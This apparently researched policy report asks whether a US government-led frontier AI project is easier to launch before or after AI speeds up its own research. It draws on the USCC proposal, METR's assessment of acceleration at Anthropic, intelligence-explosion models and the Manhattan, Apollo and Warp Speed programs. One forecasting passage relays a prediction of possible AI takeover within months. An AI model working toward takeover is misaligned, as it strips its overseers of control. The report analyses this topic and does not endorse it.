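# Is a Government-Led Frontier AI Project Easier to Start Before or After AI Speeds Up Its Own Research?

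## What is a government-led AI project, and what counts as starting early or late?

A government-led frontier AI project is a program in which a state directs the development of the most capable AI systems, either by owning the laboratories or by hiring them. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this work today, largely with private money. Since 2024, a congressional commission and a number of researchers and commentators have proposed that the US government take the lead, and others have argued strongly against it. Most of the debate is about whether to have such a project, but the timing also matters a good deal. The government could start early, while human researchers still do most of the work of improving AI, or late, once AI systems do much of that work and the stakes are clear.

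### The vocabulary

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, explains that developers often train these systems with the largest datasets and the most compute they can get. Compute is computing power, meaning the chips and data centers on which companies train and run their models. By Luong's figures, training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's American company xAI, took 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 used for Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba. She also cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI capital investment in 2025. A government that wanted to lead would have to buy, rent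 or commandeer hardware on something like that scale.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet, while most Chinese laboratories publish theirs. A government project would have to guard its weights against theft by spies.

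Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do, although authors differ widely on how capable an AI must be to qualify. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work.

How the world might get from one to the other depends on AI research automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. A better system does this research faster, so its successor arrives sooner and is better still at research. If each round shortens the next by enough, AI progress becomes much faster than before, and writers call that period an intelligence explosion. If instead each improvement is harder to find than the last, or the experiments run short of compute, the speedup is modest and then fades. The process is also called recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group's *Recursive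 Self-Denial* (2026) places at the center of the American debate over technology controls on China. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

### From light control to heavy

"Government-led" covers many arrangements, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. It helps to ask who would control the money, compute, staff, decisions to release models, and secrets (the weights and the research methods behind them) under any proposal.

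Soft nationalization, at the light end of the range, is the growth of state control over AI companies without a change of owner. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists its tools: equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls, allocation of compute, public wealth funds and national-security vetoes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, Washington already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and India may take a small share in Sarvam AI, a company supported by its public compute program. President Trump has also become more open to government stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports him telling journalists that part-ownership would make the public partners "in this revolution". Kalash considers outright seizure, which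 the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner speculated about, unlikely in most democracies, but thinks nationalization in his own broader sense has already begun.

That definition is broad. Kalash himself wants public stakes to sit in a ring-fenced fund with capped or suspended voting rights and no special power over what models produce, partly because a state that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has a conflict of interest. A government with such a stake shares in the profits of frontier AI without directing it. A veto over releases or a say in who gets chips does give a government some control, but soft nationalization starts to become leadership only when a single authority holds enough of these powers.

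In a contracted public-private program, the government sets a goal and pays companies to reach it. The companies keep their employees, and the contract specifies who decides on model releases and who may access the weights. In a variant, the government owns the plant and a company runs it. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes this arrangement for a drone factory, and a national data center could operate on the same terms.

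In a single merged national project, the government would go further and gather the leading laboratories' researchers, chips and model weights into one organization with one chain of command. This centralization is separate from ownership. A state could own three AI companies and let them compete, or merge three under contract without buying any of them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for outright government ownership because he thinks oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

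Finally, several states could pool resources in a joint project, as European governments did for particle physics at CERN. This might feel no different from a national project to the companies, but it would be much harder for the governments, which would have to agree on releases and trust one another with secrets. Diplomacy between the United States and China is nowhere near a joint project. IFP recommends that the two countries use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

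| Form | Money | Compute | Staff | Release decisions | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | Mostly private, some public equity or subsidy | Private; the state may ration chips or grant access | Company employees | Company, perhaps under a state veto | Company, under state security rules |
| Contracted program | Public payments beside private capital | Company-owned, or state-owned and company-run | Company employees, some with security clearances | Whatever the contract provides | Shared under contract |
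| Merged national project | Mainly public | State | One organization under state direction | State | State, probably classified |
| Coalition of states | Members' contributions | Pooled | Drawn from member countries | Joint vote or treaty rule | Shared among members |

### The "Manhattan Project-like" proposal

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. All twelve members of the commission voted for the report.

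Under that name, the commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and funding to match. They also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the higher of two priority levels in a system that requires suppliers to fill certain government orders before those of other customers. The project would therefore have had priority for chips and equipment.

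This is a contracted program. The two requests involve no merger of laboratories, no public ownership and no secrecy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program as contracts with industry too.

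The commission defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all ..." and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first condition by matching people, but to meet the second it would have to beat the best of them at everything, which is close to what others mean by superintelligence. AI research is one of those tasks, so any system that met the full definition could already do it better than the best humans. A government that waited for AI research to be automated before trying to build such a system would be starting when others were close to having one.

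Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters in a story that ThePrint carried that China was "racing towards AGI". But Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. Luong points out that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable systems and does not equate them with human intelligence. This weakens the commission's case, but Kuiken had a second argument that does not depend on Beijing's intentions. He told Axios that the United States should assume that China may surprise it at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China is ahead. If he is right, waiting for a clear signal is a poor plan, because it may not come.

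Little came of the commission's proposal for an AGI program. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission offered no specific funding plan, and in early 2025 Congress was busy with a budget bill. In its public list for 2025, the commission did not repeat the AGI program but asked for a national goal in quantum computing by 2030. One item, on advanced technology competition with China, refers to a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether the program is still proposed there. According to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the government three immediate roles: to accelerate innovation, build infrastructure, and make American technology the foundation of AI use abroad. Those roles do not include directing frontier development. In November 2026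 the commission returned to AI in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, with a chapter on China's effort to control the whole chain from silicon wafers to model weights.

### The Apollo alternative

Some critics of the proposal wanted a different kind of national program. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the legal and security publication *Lawfare*, Chessen and Martell (2025) take Apollo as the better model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo was public, civilian and broad, whereas the Manhattan Project was classified, military and aimed at a single use. By their figures, both programs cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, or some $100 billion today.

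Their main argument is that people adopt technology they trust, and that a secret, militarized and centralized AGI effort would be about the surest way to lose that trust while concentrating power in few hands. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. The public still turned away from it, partly because of its association with the bomb. They also doubt that AGI would work as a "wonder weapon". If it is more like electricity, useful in many fields, then the country that spreads it through its economy gains more than the country that invents it in secret. And China might win a race to build data centers and power stations, since it is very good at building both.

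So they propose a program that would spread AI through schools and small businesses, pay for civilian uses such as health care, fund technical approaches that companies neglect, invest in safety and security research, build a national data infrastructure, expand the energy supply, and use diplomacy to keep the contest with China from escalating. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects to nuclear analogies in general, arguing that they are misdirecting AI policy.

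The two camps are closer on some points than their labels suggest. Kuiken wanted contracts with companies, and Chessen and Martell also want the government to work with companies. They differ over how wide the program should be and whether to present it as a race. The Apollo model also has a difficulty that its proposal does not address. Most of its parts concern what surrounds the frontier laboratories and would not put the government in charge of what those laboratories build. Several parts, such as new nuclear plants and a population at ease with AI, take many years, so the program would be of little use unless it started early. Even then, it might not satisfy people who want the state in control during an intelligence explosion.

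### Early, late and in between

A government starts early if it begins the project before the automation of AI research has clearly sped up progress, and late if it begins afterwards. Automation comes task by task, so no single day divides the two periods, and observers will disagree about which one they are in even with good measurements of how much research has sped up. Company staff may notice a change months before officials do. A project can also start gradually, as when a government first writes security rules, then buys compute, then signs contracts.

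A government project also needs set-up time, the months between the decision to start it and the first frontier work done under government direction. The window is the time from the first clear signs of an intelligence explosion to the arrival of superintelligence. If the window lasts *w* months, the government decides *d* months into it, and set-up takes *s* months, then the project has *w* − *d* − *s* months of work before superintelligence arrives. In an invented example, a government that decides 6 months into a 24-month window and needs 12 months to set up gets 6 months of work. If the window is 12 months, it gets none, because the project is ready 6 months after superintelligence arrives. If the government had decided a year before the first signs (so that *d* is −12), the project would be ready as the window opened in either case.

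This simple calculation treats set-up time as fixed. Set-up might well take longer as the companies grow, or less time in an emergency. A government might also lengthen the window by slowing the work down. Still, the calculation shows how a project can start late even if the government decides early.

### Three different questions

"Easier to start" can mean easier to get approved or easier to carry out, and people often mix in a third question, whether it would be better to have the project at all. A project is easier to get approved when the president, Congress, the companies and the public are more willing to agree to it. It is easier to carry out when the people in charge can assemble staff, compute, security and legal authority in the time they have. Whether it is better to have depends on how the world would go with it and without it.

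Whether a project can win approval, whether anyone can run it, and whether it is a good idea are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Twelve commissioners unanimously approved the AGI program, but their vote wasn't evidence that anyone could run it. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects political control of AI altogether, an objection that would apply even if a project were easy to launch. Much bad reasoning about timing treats an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. If voters will demand a project once they see the danger, approval may be easier to win later, but it doesn't follow that the government should wait, because the delay may leave too little time to do the job. Similarly, if a late project would be chaotic, it doesn't follow that the government should start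 now, because an early project might not win approval, and having no project might be better than starting one at either time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, named this tension the "dilemma of control". To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about or foresee them while they can still change the technology, and these two conditions seldom hold together. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes Collingridge's best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, traces this to how technologies normally develop. Early on, a technology can still take many forms, but its effects only appear as people deploy it, scale it up and build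 their economic and social lives around it.

A government-led AI project fits the pattern fairly well. Officials who start early must commit money and authority before they know whether an intelligence explosion will happen. If they wait, they will know more, but they will face companies, investors and customers whose plans assume private control. Collingridge partly blamed lead times, scale and competition for the inflexibility of mature technologies, and all three are prominent in frontier AI.

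Collingridge's argument fits this case less closely in two ways. First, the technologies he described became hard to change because they had spread through a whole society, as cars did. The most advanced AI models come from a handful of companies with large, visible data centers, so a determined state might find late control easier than his argument suggests. Second, he advised governments to prefer decisions they could later reverse or correct, rather than act early on a guess or put their hopes in better forecasting. A national AI project may be as hard to undo as the technology it was meant to steer once it has staff, secrets and suppliers.

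## Has AI research begun to speed itself up, and how long would the window last?

AI research has probably begun to speed itself up at one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent much of the autumn of 2026 inside the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the gain. The estimate has a wide range and covers only one company. Still, a government that decides on a project today may already be too late to start before the speedup. How much that matters depends on how long the window lasts. Some forecasters put it at about a year, but under other assumptions it could last ten.

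### How the loop works

A company can get a better model by training on more compute or by finding algorithms that use compute more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures algorithmic efficiency by how little compute a company needs to reach a given level of capability. On one simple version of this measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

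Better algorithms are enough to drive the loop. Each one lets the company train a more capable model, which helps researchers find the next one. The loop doesn't need new chips, so writers call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Research isn't necessarily five times faster as a result, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team now needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to need, so it works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made coding instant, the team would only double its pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic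 says it has run into this limit because people have to review the code Claude writes, and that review has become the constraint.

Review may be fairly easy to automate. Experiments are a harder limit, because researchers have to test an idea about training on expensive chips to learn whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If AI systems produced ten times as many ideas and the company had the same chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Better researchers might need fewer experiments per discovery, which would ease this limit, but economists don't know how far clever researchers can substitute for compute. One attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

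Judgment is the other likely constraint. AI systems may be good at carrying out a research plan but poor at choosing one, a weakness researchers call a lack of taste. A company with a million such systems would still depend on a few hundred people to decide what they should work on.

### What decides whether progress speeds up or fades

All of these constraints feed into a single number. Call it *E*: the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement goes up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, with staff and chips held constant. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues,

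*E* = *a* + (*b* × *c*)

Here *a* is the direct effect of today's algorithms on the search for new ones, *b* is how strongly AI capabilities speed up that search, and *c* is how strongly better algorithms raise capabilities. A shortage of experiments or of judgment lowers *b*. Older industries, from farming to semiconductors, had no AI to help with the search, and *a* alone was well below 1, so steady progress took more and more researchers.

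Progress keeps accelerating without outside help if *E* is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if *E* is exactly 1, and slows down if *E* is below 1. The table gives an invented example in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and *E* stays constant.

| *E* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10 years |
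| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. That takes three years or ten, depending on a fairly small difference in *E*. But after two doublings, about a year in, the fast case is less than two months ahead of the slow one. A government watching from outside would struggle to tell the two cases apart in that first year, when it would be choosing its timing.

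Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has done much of the work on how large a software explosion might be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a related parameter, *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The size of the explosion also depends on how much faster research goes when AI first takes it over, and on how far software is from its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates rest on guesses about inputs that nobody has measured well.

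Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026 of how much AI speeds up its own research. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain had been about 9 percent per point since coding agents came out, and found that it had been rising. By these estimates, acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but they didn't rule out that it soon would be.

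Progress can be fast even if the figure is below 15 percent. The threshold applies to a loop that would keep accelerating with no new people or chips, and AI companies add both every year. AI could also double the pace of research without accelerating it further. For a government trying to judge whether it is early or late, a lasting doubling would already be a clear rise in pace.

### What the companies report about themselves

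Most of the evidence on automation comes from the companies whose research is being automated. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's research work by how much of it Claude does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done.

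OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that ran four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, according to a personal blog, The Random Archivist's *2027* (2026).

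The largest estimates come from company staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as company productivity. METR had raised similar doubts in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, where it objected to the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR later found.

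### An outside estimate

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, the scores imply that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, compared with the earlier rate. METR judged the overall figure to be "around twice", but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

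The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two problems with the measure itself. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look good by comparison.

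METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it, but called this estimate very uncertain. People still direct the research and mostly use the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that confidential information wouldn't speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

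Anthropic's documents from the same months give lower figures. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document published with the model in September, the company reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

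People who rely on public data had some reason to doubt that anything had changed. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at released models can see an unchanged trend apart from a single jump at the Mythos model. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. It seems safe to say that AI has noticeably sped up research at Anthropic, and a doubling is a decent guess. There is much less evidence for a doubling across the whole industry.

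For a government, the delay in learning about the acceleration matters as much as its size. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So company insiders could see the change months before the public, and officials without inside access would have realized late that the window had opened.

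### Forecasts of the next few years

METR's assessment led several forecasters to revise their views within days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, about five months ahead of the scenario. Unless someone deliberately slows progress, they all now expect 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

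They reached the date in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in their inputs. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. A simple model by Davidson gives superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain the explosion. These methods are less independent than they look, since most rely on data from Anthropic and some rely on the self-reports that METR distrusts.

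The group's record is a reason for caution. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for fully automated coding about three to five years later, partly because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August 2026. Even their most aggressive forecast at the time put the chance of a speedup as large as the one METR's figures implied in November at less than 4 percent. They acknowledged the surprise, but a government that had planned around these forecasts would have changed its schedule by years twice within twelve months.

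Others moved in the same direction. More than 20 researchers and company figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, had written in September that some tentative extrapolations pointed to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. By November 19, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) was reporting for the government technology site Nextgov that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, relays the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz's own view is milder. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of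 2028, and thinks some people are overreacting.

### The case from sheer numbers, and its limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue for a rapid transition without relying on *E*. They start from the number of AI systems that the world can run. By their estimates from early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. Total research effort barely changes while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as people do, it grows many times over within a year or two, even if the trends only continue at the same pace. They conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress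 in less than a decade.

This is a claim about technology in general, and most of the decade in question would come after AI research is automated. But it shows how a fast window would affect a government. If the whole twentieth century had run ten times as fast, they write, the first atomic bomb would have fallen three months after the Manhattan Project began. Legislatures don't meet ten times as often because research has sped up, and officials don't learn ten times as fast. AI advisers could help with some of this, but people would still have to make the decisions.

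The argument's weak point is that it measures research effort by counting researchers. If AI systems lack research taste, or if experiments are scarce, 25 times as many AI systems will produce far less than 25 times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect training compute and algorithms together to improve more slowly, by about fivefold a year over the coming decade, compared with tenfold or more in the recent past. They think the biggest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs.

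Cunningham and colleagues describe some ways a real acceleration could stall. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, the total falls only by half. Some algorithms are also close to their maximum efficiency. Software that already uses 50 percent of what a chip can do can be improved at most twofold. Progress would then be fast while the easy gains last and slow afterward. A government could easily mistake the start of such a spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

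Or AI might improve mainly at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, coding and tuning algorithms, and much less at the rest of what people do. Algorithmic efficiency could then rise very fast while superintelligence in the full sense remained some way off, perhaps because good data on harder tasks was lacking. Better AI would still bring in revenue to pay for more chips, but progress by this route would be slower because it requires building factories and power stations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes a future in which the trend stalls because the curves flatten or because energy and chips run short. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had seen no flattening so far. METR likewise found no major obstacle to another twelve months of progress, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment and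 said it was not confident.

### Three windows

Nobody can say which of these accounts is right, so it makes sense to test any plan for a government project against more than one. For an outside observer, the first clear sign that AI research had begun to speed itself up was arguably METR's assessment in November 2026. An Anthropic researcher might place the first clear sign a year earlier.

The shortest window worth planning for is about six months. For it to be that short, *E* would have to be well above 1, experiments would have to matter less than most economists think, and the companies would have to keep their best models secret until late. Christiano's warning falls in this range. A government that took six months to decide would have no time left to set up a project, however quickly it could do so.

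A window of about two years would run from late 2026 to late 2028. This fits a feedback loop that is barely strong enough to sustain itself, or a fast one that people deliberately slow down. It is also consistent with the AI Futures Project being right about the order of events but somewhat early on the dates. A government that decided within six months would have at least a year and a half left for everything else. On the evidence of late 2026, this seems the best guess of the three, though not by much.

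If AI doubles or triples the pace of research before a shortage of chips, experiments or judgment limits further gains, the window could last a decade. Progress would depend largely on how quickly new power stations and chip factories were built, as it does now, and officials would have time to see how the first automated laboratories turned out. They might also spend several years unsure whether an intelligence explosion was under way.

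## What do earlier crash programs show about when governments start and how long it takes?

If the window lasts two years, a government has to decide to start a project, set it up and do some useful work within that time. Three American crash programs give some idea of how long these steps take: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, and Operation Warp Speed, which backed the first Covid-19 vaccines. Each time, the government took longer to start after the first warning than to reach full scale once it had started.

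The delays in the table are differences between calendar months, so any of them could be off by a few weeks.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Sputnik, October 1957 | Pneumonia cases in Wuhan, December 2019 |
| Event that moved leaders | British report that a bomb was feasible, October 1941 | First human in space, April 1961 | Covid-19 spreads in the United States, March 2020 |
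| Formal start | Army sets up its bomb district, August 1942 | Kennedy asks Congress for a moon landing, May 1961 | Launch, May 2020 |
| Full-scale work | Roosevelt approves full-size plants, December 1942 | NASA settles its route to the moon, July 1962 | Large trials and bulk orders, July 2020 |
| Result | First test, July 1945 | First landing, July 1969 | First vaccine authorized, December 2020 |
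| Warning to moving event | 26 months | 42 months | 3 months |
| Moving event to start | 10 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Start to full scale | 4 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| Full scale to result | 31 months | 84 months | 5 months |
| Cost | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) | Roughly $18 billion committed by late 2020 |
| Peak staff | 125,310 | About 400,000, mostly at contractors | Hundreds in government; no overall count for the companies |

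Some of these dates are a matter of judgment. For example, one could date the start of the bomb project to January 1942, when President Roosevelt tentatively approved it. The wait before the start would then shrink to 29 months and the time from start to full scale would grow to 11 months, but the wait would still be much longer.

### The bomb

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that it might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. Roosevelt took more than two months to meet the adviser who brought him the letter, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. He worried at first about where to find the money, but once persuaded, he set up a committee within about a week.

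The committee did very little. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's chain-reaction research at Columbia University. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes the reorganizations that followed. In June 1940 Roosevelt put the work under a new defense research committee led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. That body could pay for research but lacked the authority to develop and buy the results, so in June 1941 Bush got an office with more authority. In December he took direct charge of the work, and during 1942 he handed it to the Army in stages. The uranium committee also dropped its foreign-born members in 1940, in deference to the Army and Navy, although foreign-born scientists had first raised the alarm.

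Evidence that a bomb would work changed the government's mind. In 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Bush took the news to Roosevelt on October 9, two months before Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build one and at what cost, but to come back to him before starting production. Bush sent his confirmation in late November. Roosevelt replied with a handwritten "OK" on January 19, 1942, after the United States had entered the war. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the project, which had been short of money and had no deadlines, had plenty of money by that spring but too little time.

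The project then grew extremely fast. The Army district spent $24,000 in September 1942 and $111 million in August 1944, according to monthly accounts from the official history that a reader posted under Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* The payroll peaked in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up the district. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, estimates that around half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. The total is so high because builders at the main sites left at a rate of 17 to 20 percent a month. The laboratories at Los Alamos and nearby, where scientists designed the weapon, employed a couple of thousand people at most. Nearly everyone else built or ran the plants that made the bomb's uranium and plutonium.

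Officials did not know what the Manhattan Project would cost. Vannevar Bush guessed $400 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but it cost about five times that. Because the project was secret, most of Congress did not know about the overrun.

The atomic bomb project benefited from a small early start. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* says that "no single decision" created the project, and that the essential pieces were in place by January 1942: a science organization at the top of government, direct access to the president, some money, and the Army's agreement in principle. The government had put most of these together during the slow early years, for very little money. Without them, the Army would have had much less to build on in 1942.

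But the project missed its original purpose. Its founders wanted a bomb before Hitler had one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. If Germany had been as close to a bomb as they feared, the two years of small grants might have been a disaster.

### The moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which alarmed the American public. Congress created NASA the next year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, preliminary discussions of the Apollo moon program began in 1960, but Congress didn't decide to fund it until 1961, after the Soviet Union had put a man in space. Yuri Gagarin flew on April 12, and President Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing six weeks later, on May 25.

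Sputnik and Gagarin's flight were the same kind of shock, but only the second led to a moon program. This was probably partly because Kennedy, the new president, wanted a contest he could win. But the response to Sputnik had also given him a civilian space agency that, by 1961, had already thought about a trip to the moon and was developing a very large rocket engine. If Gagarin's flight had come first, Kennedy would have had to create the agency before assigning it the moon program.

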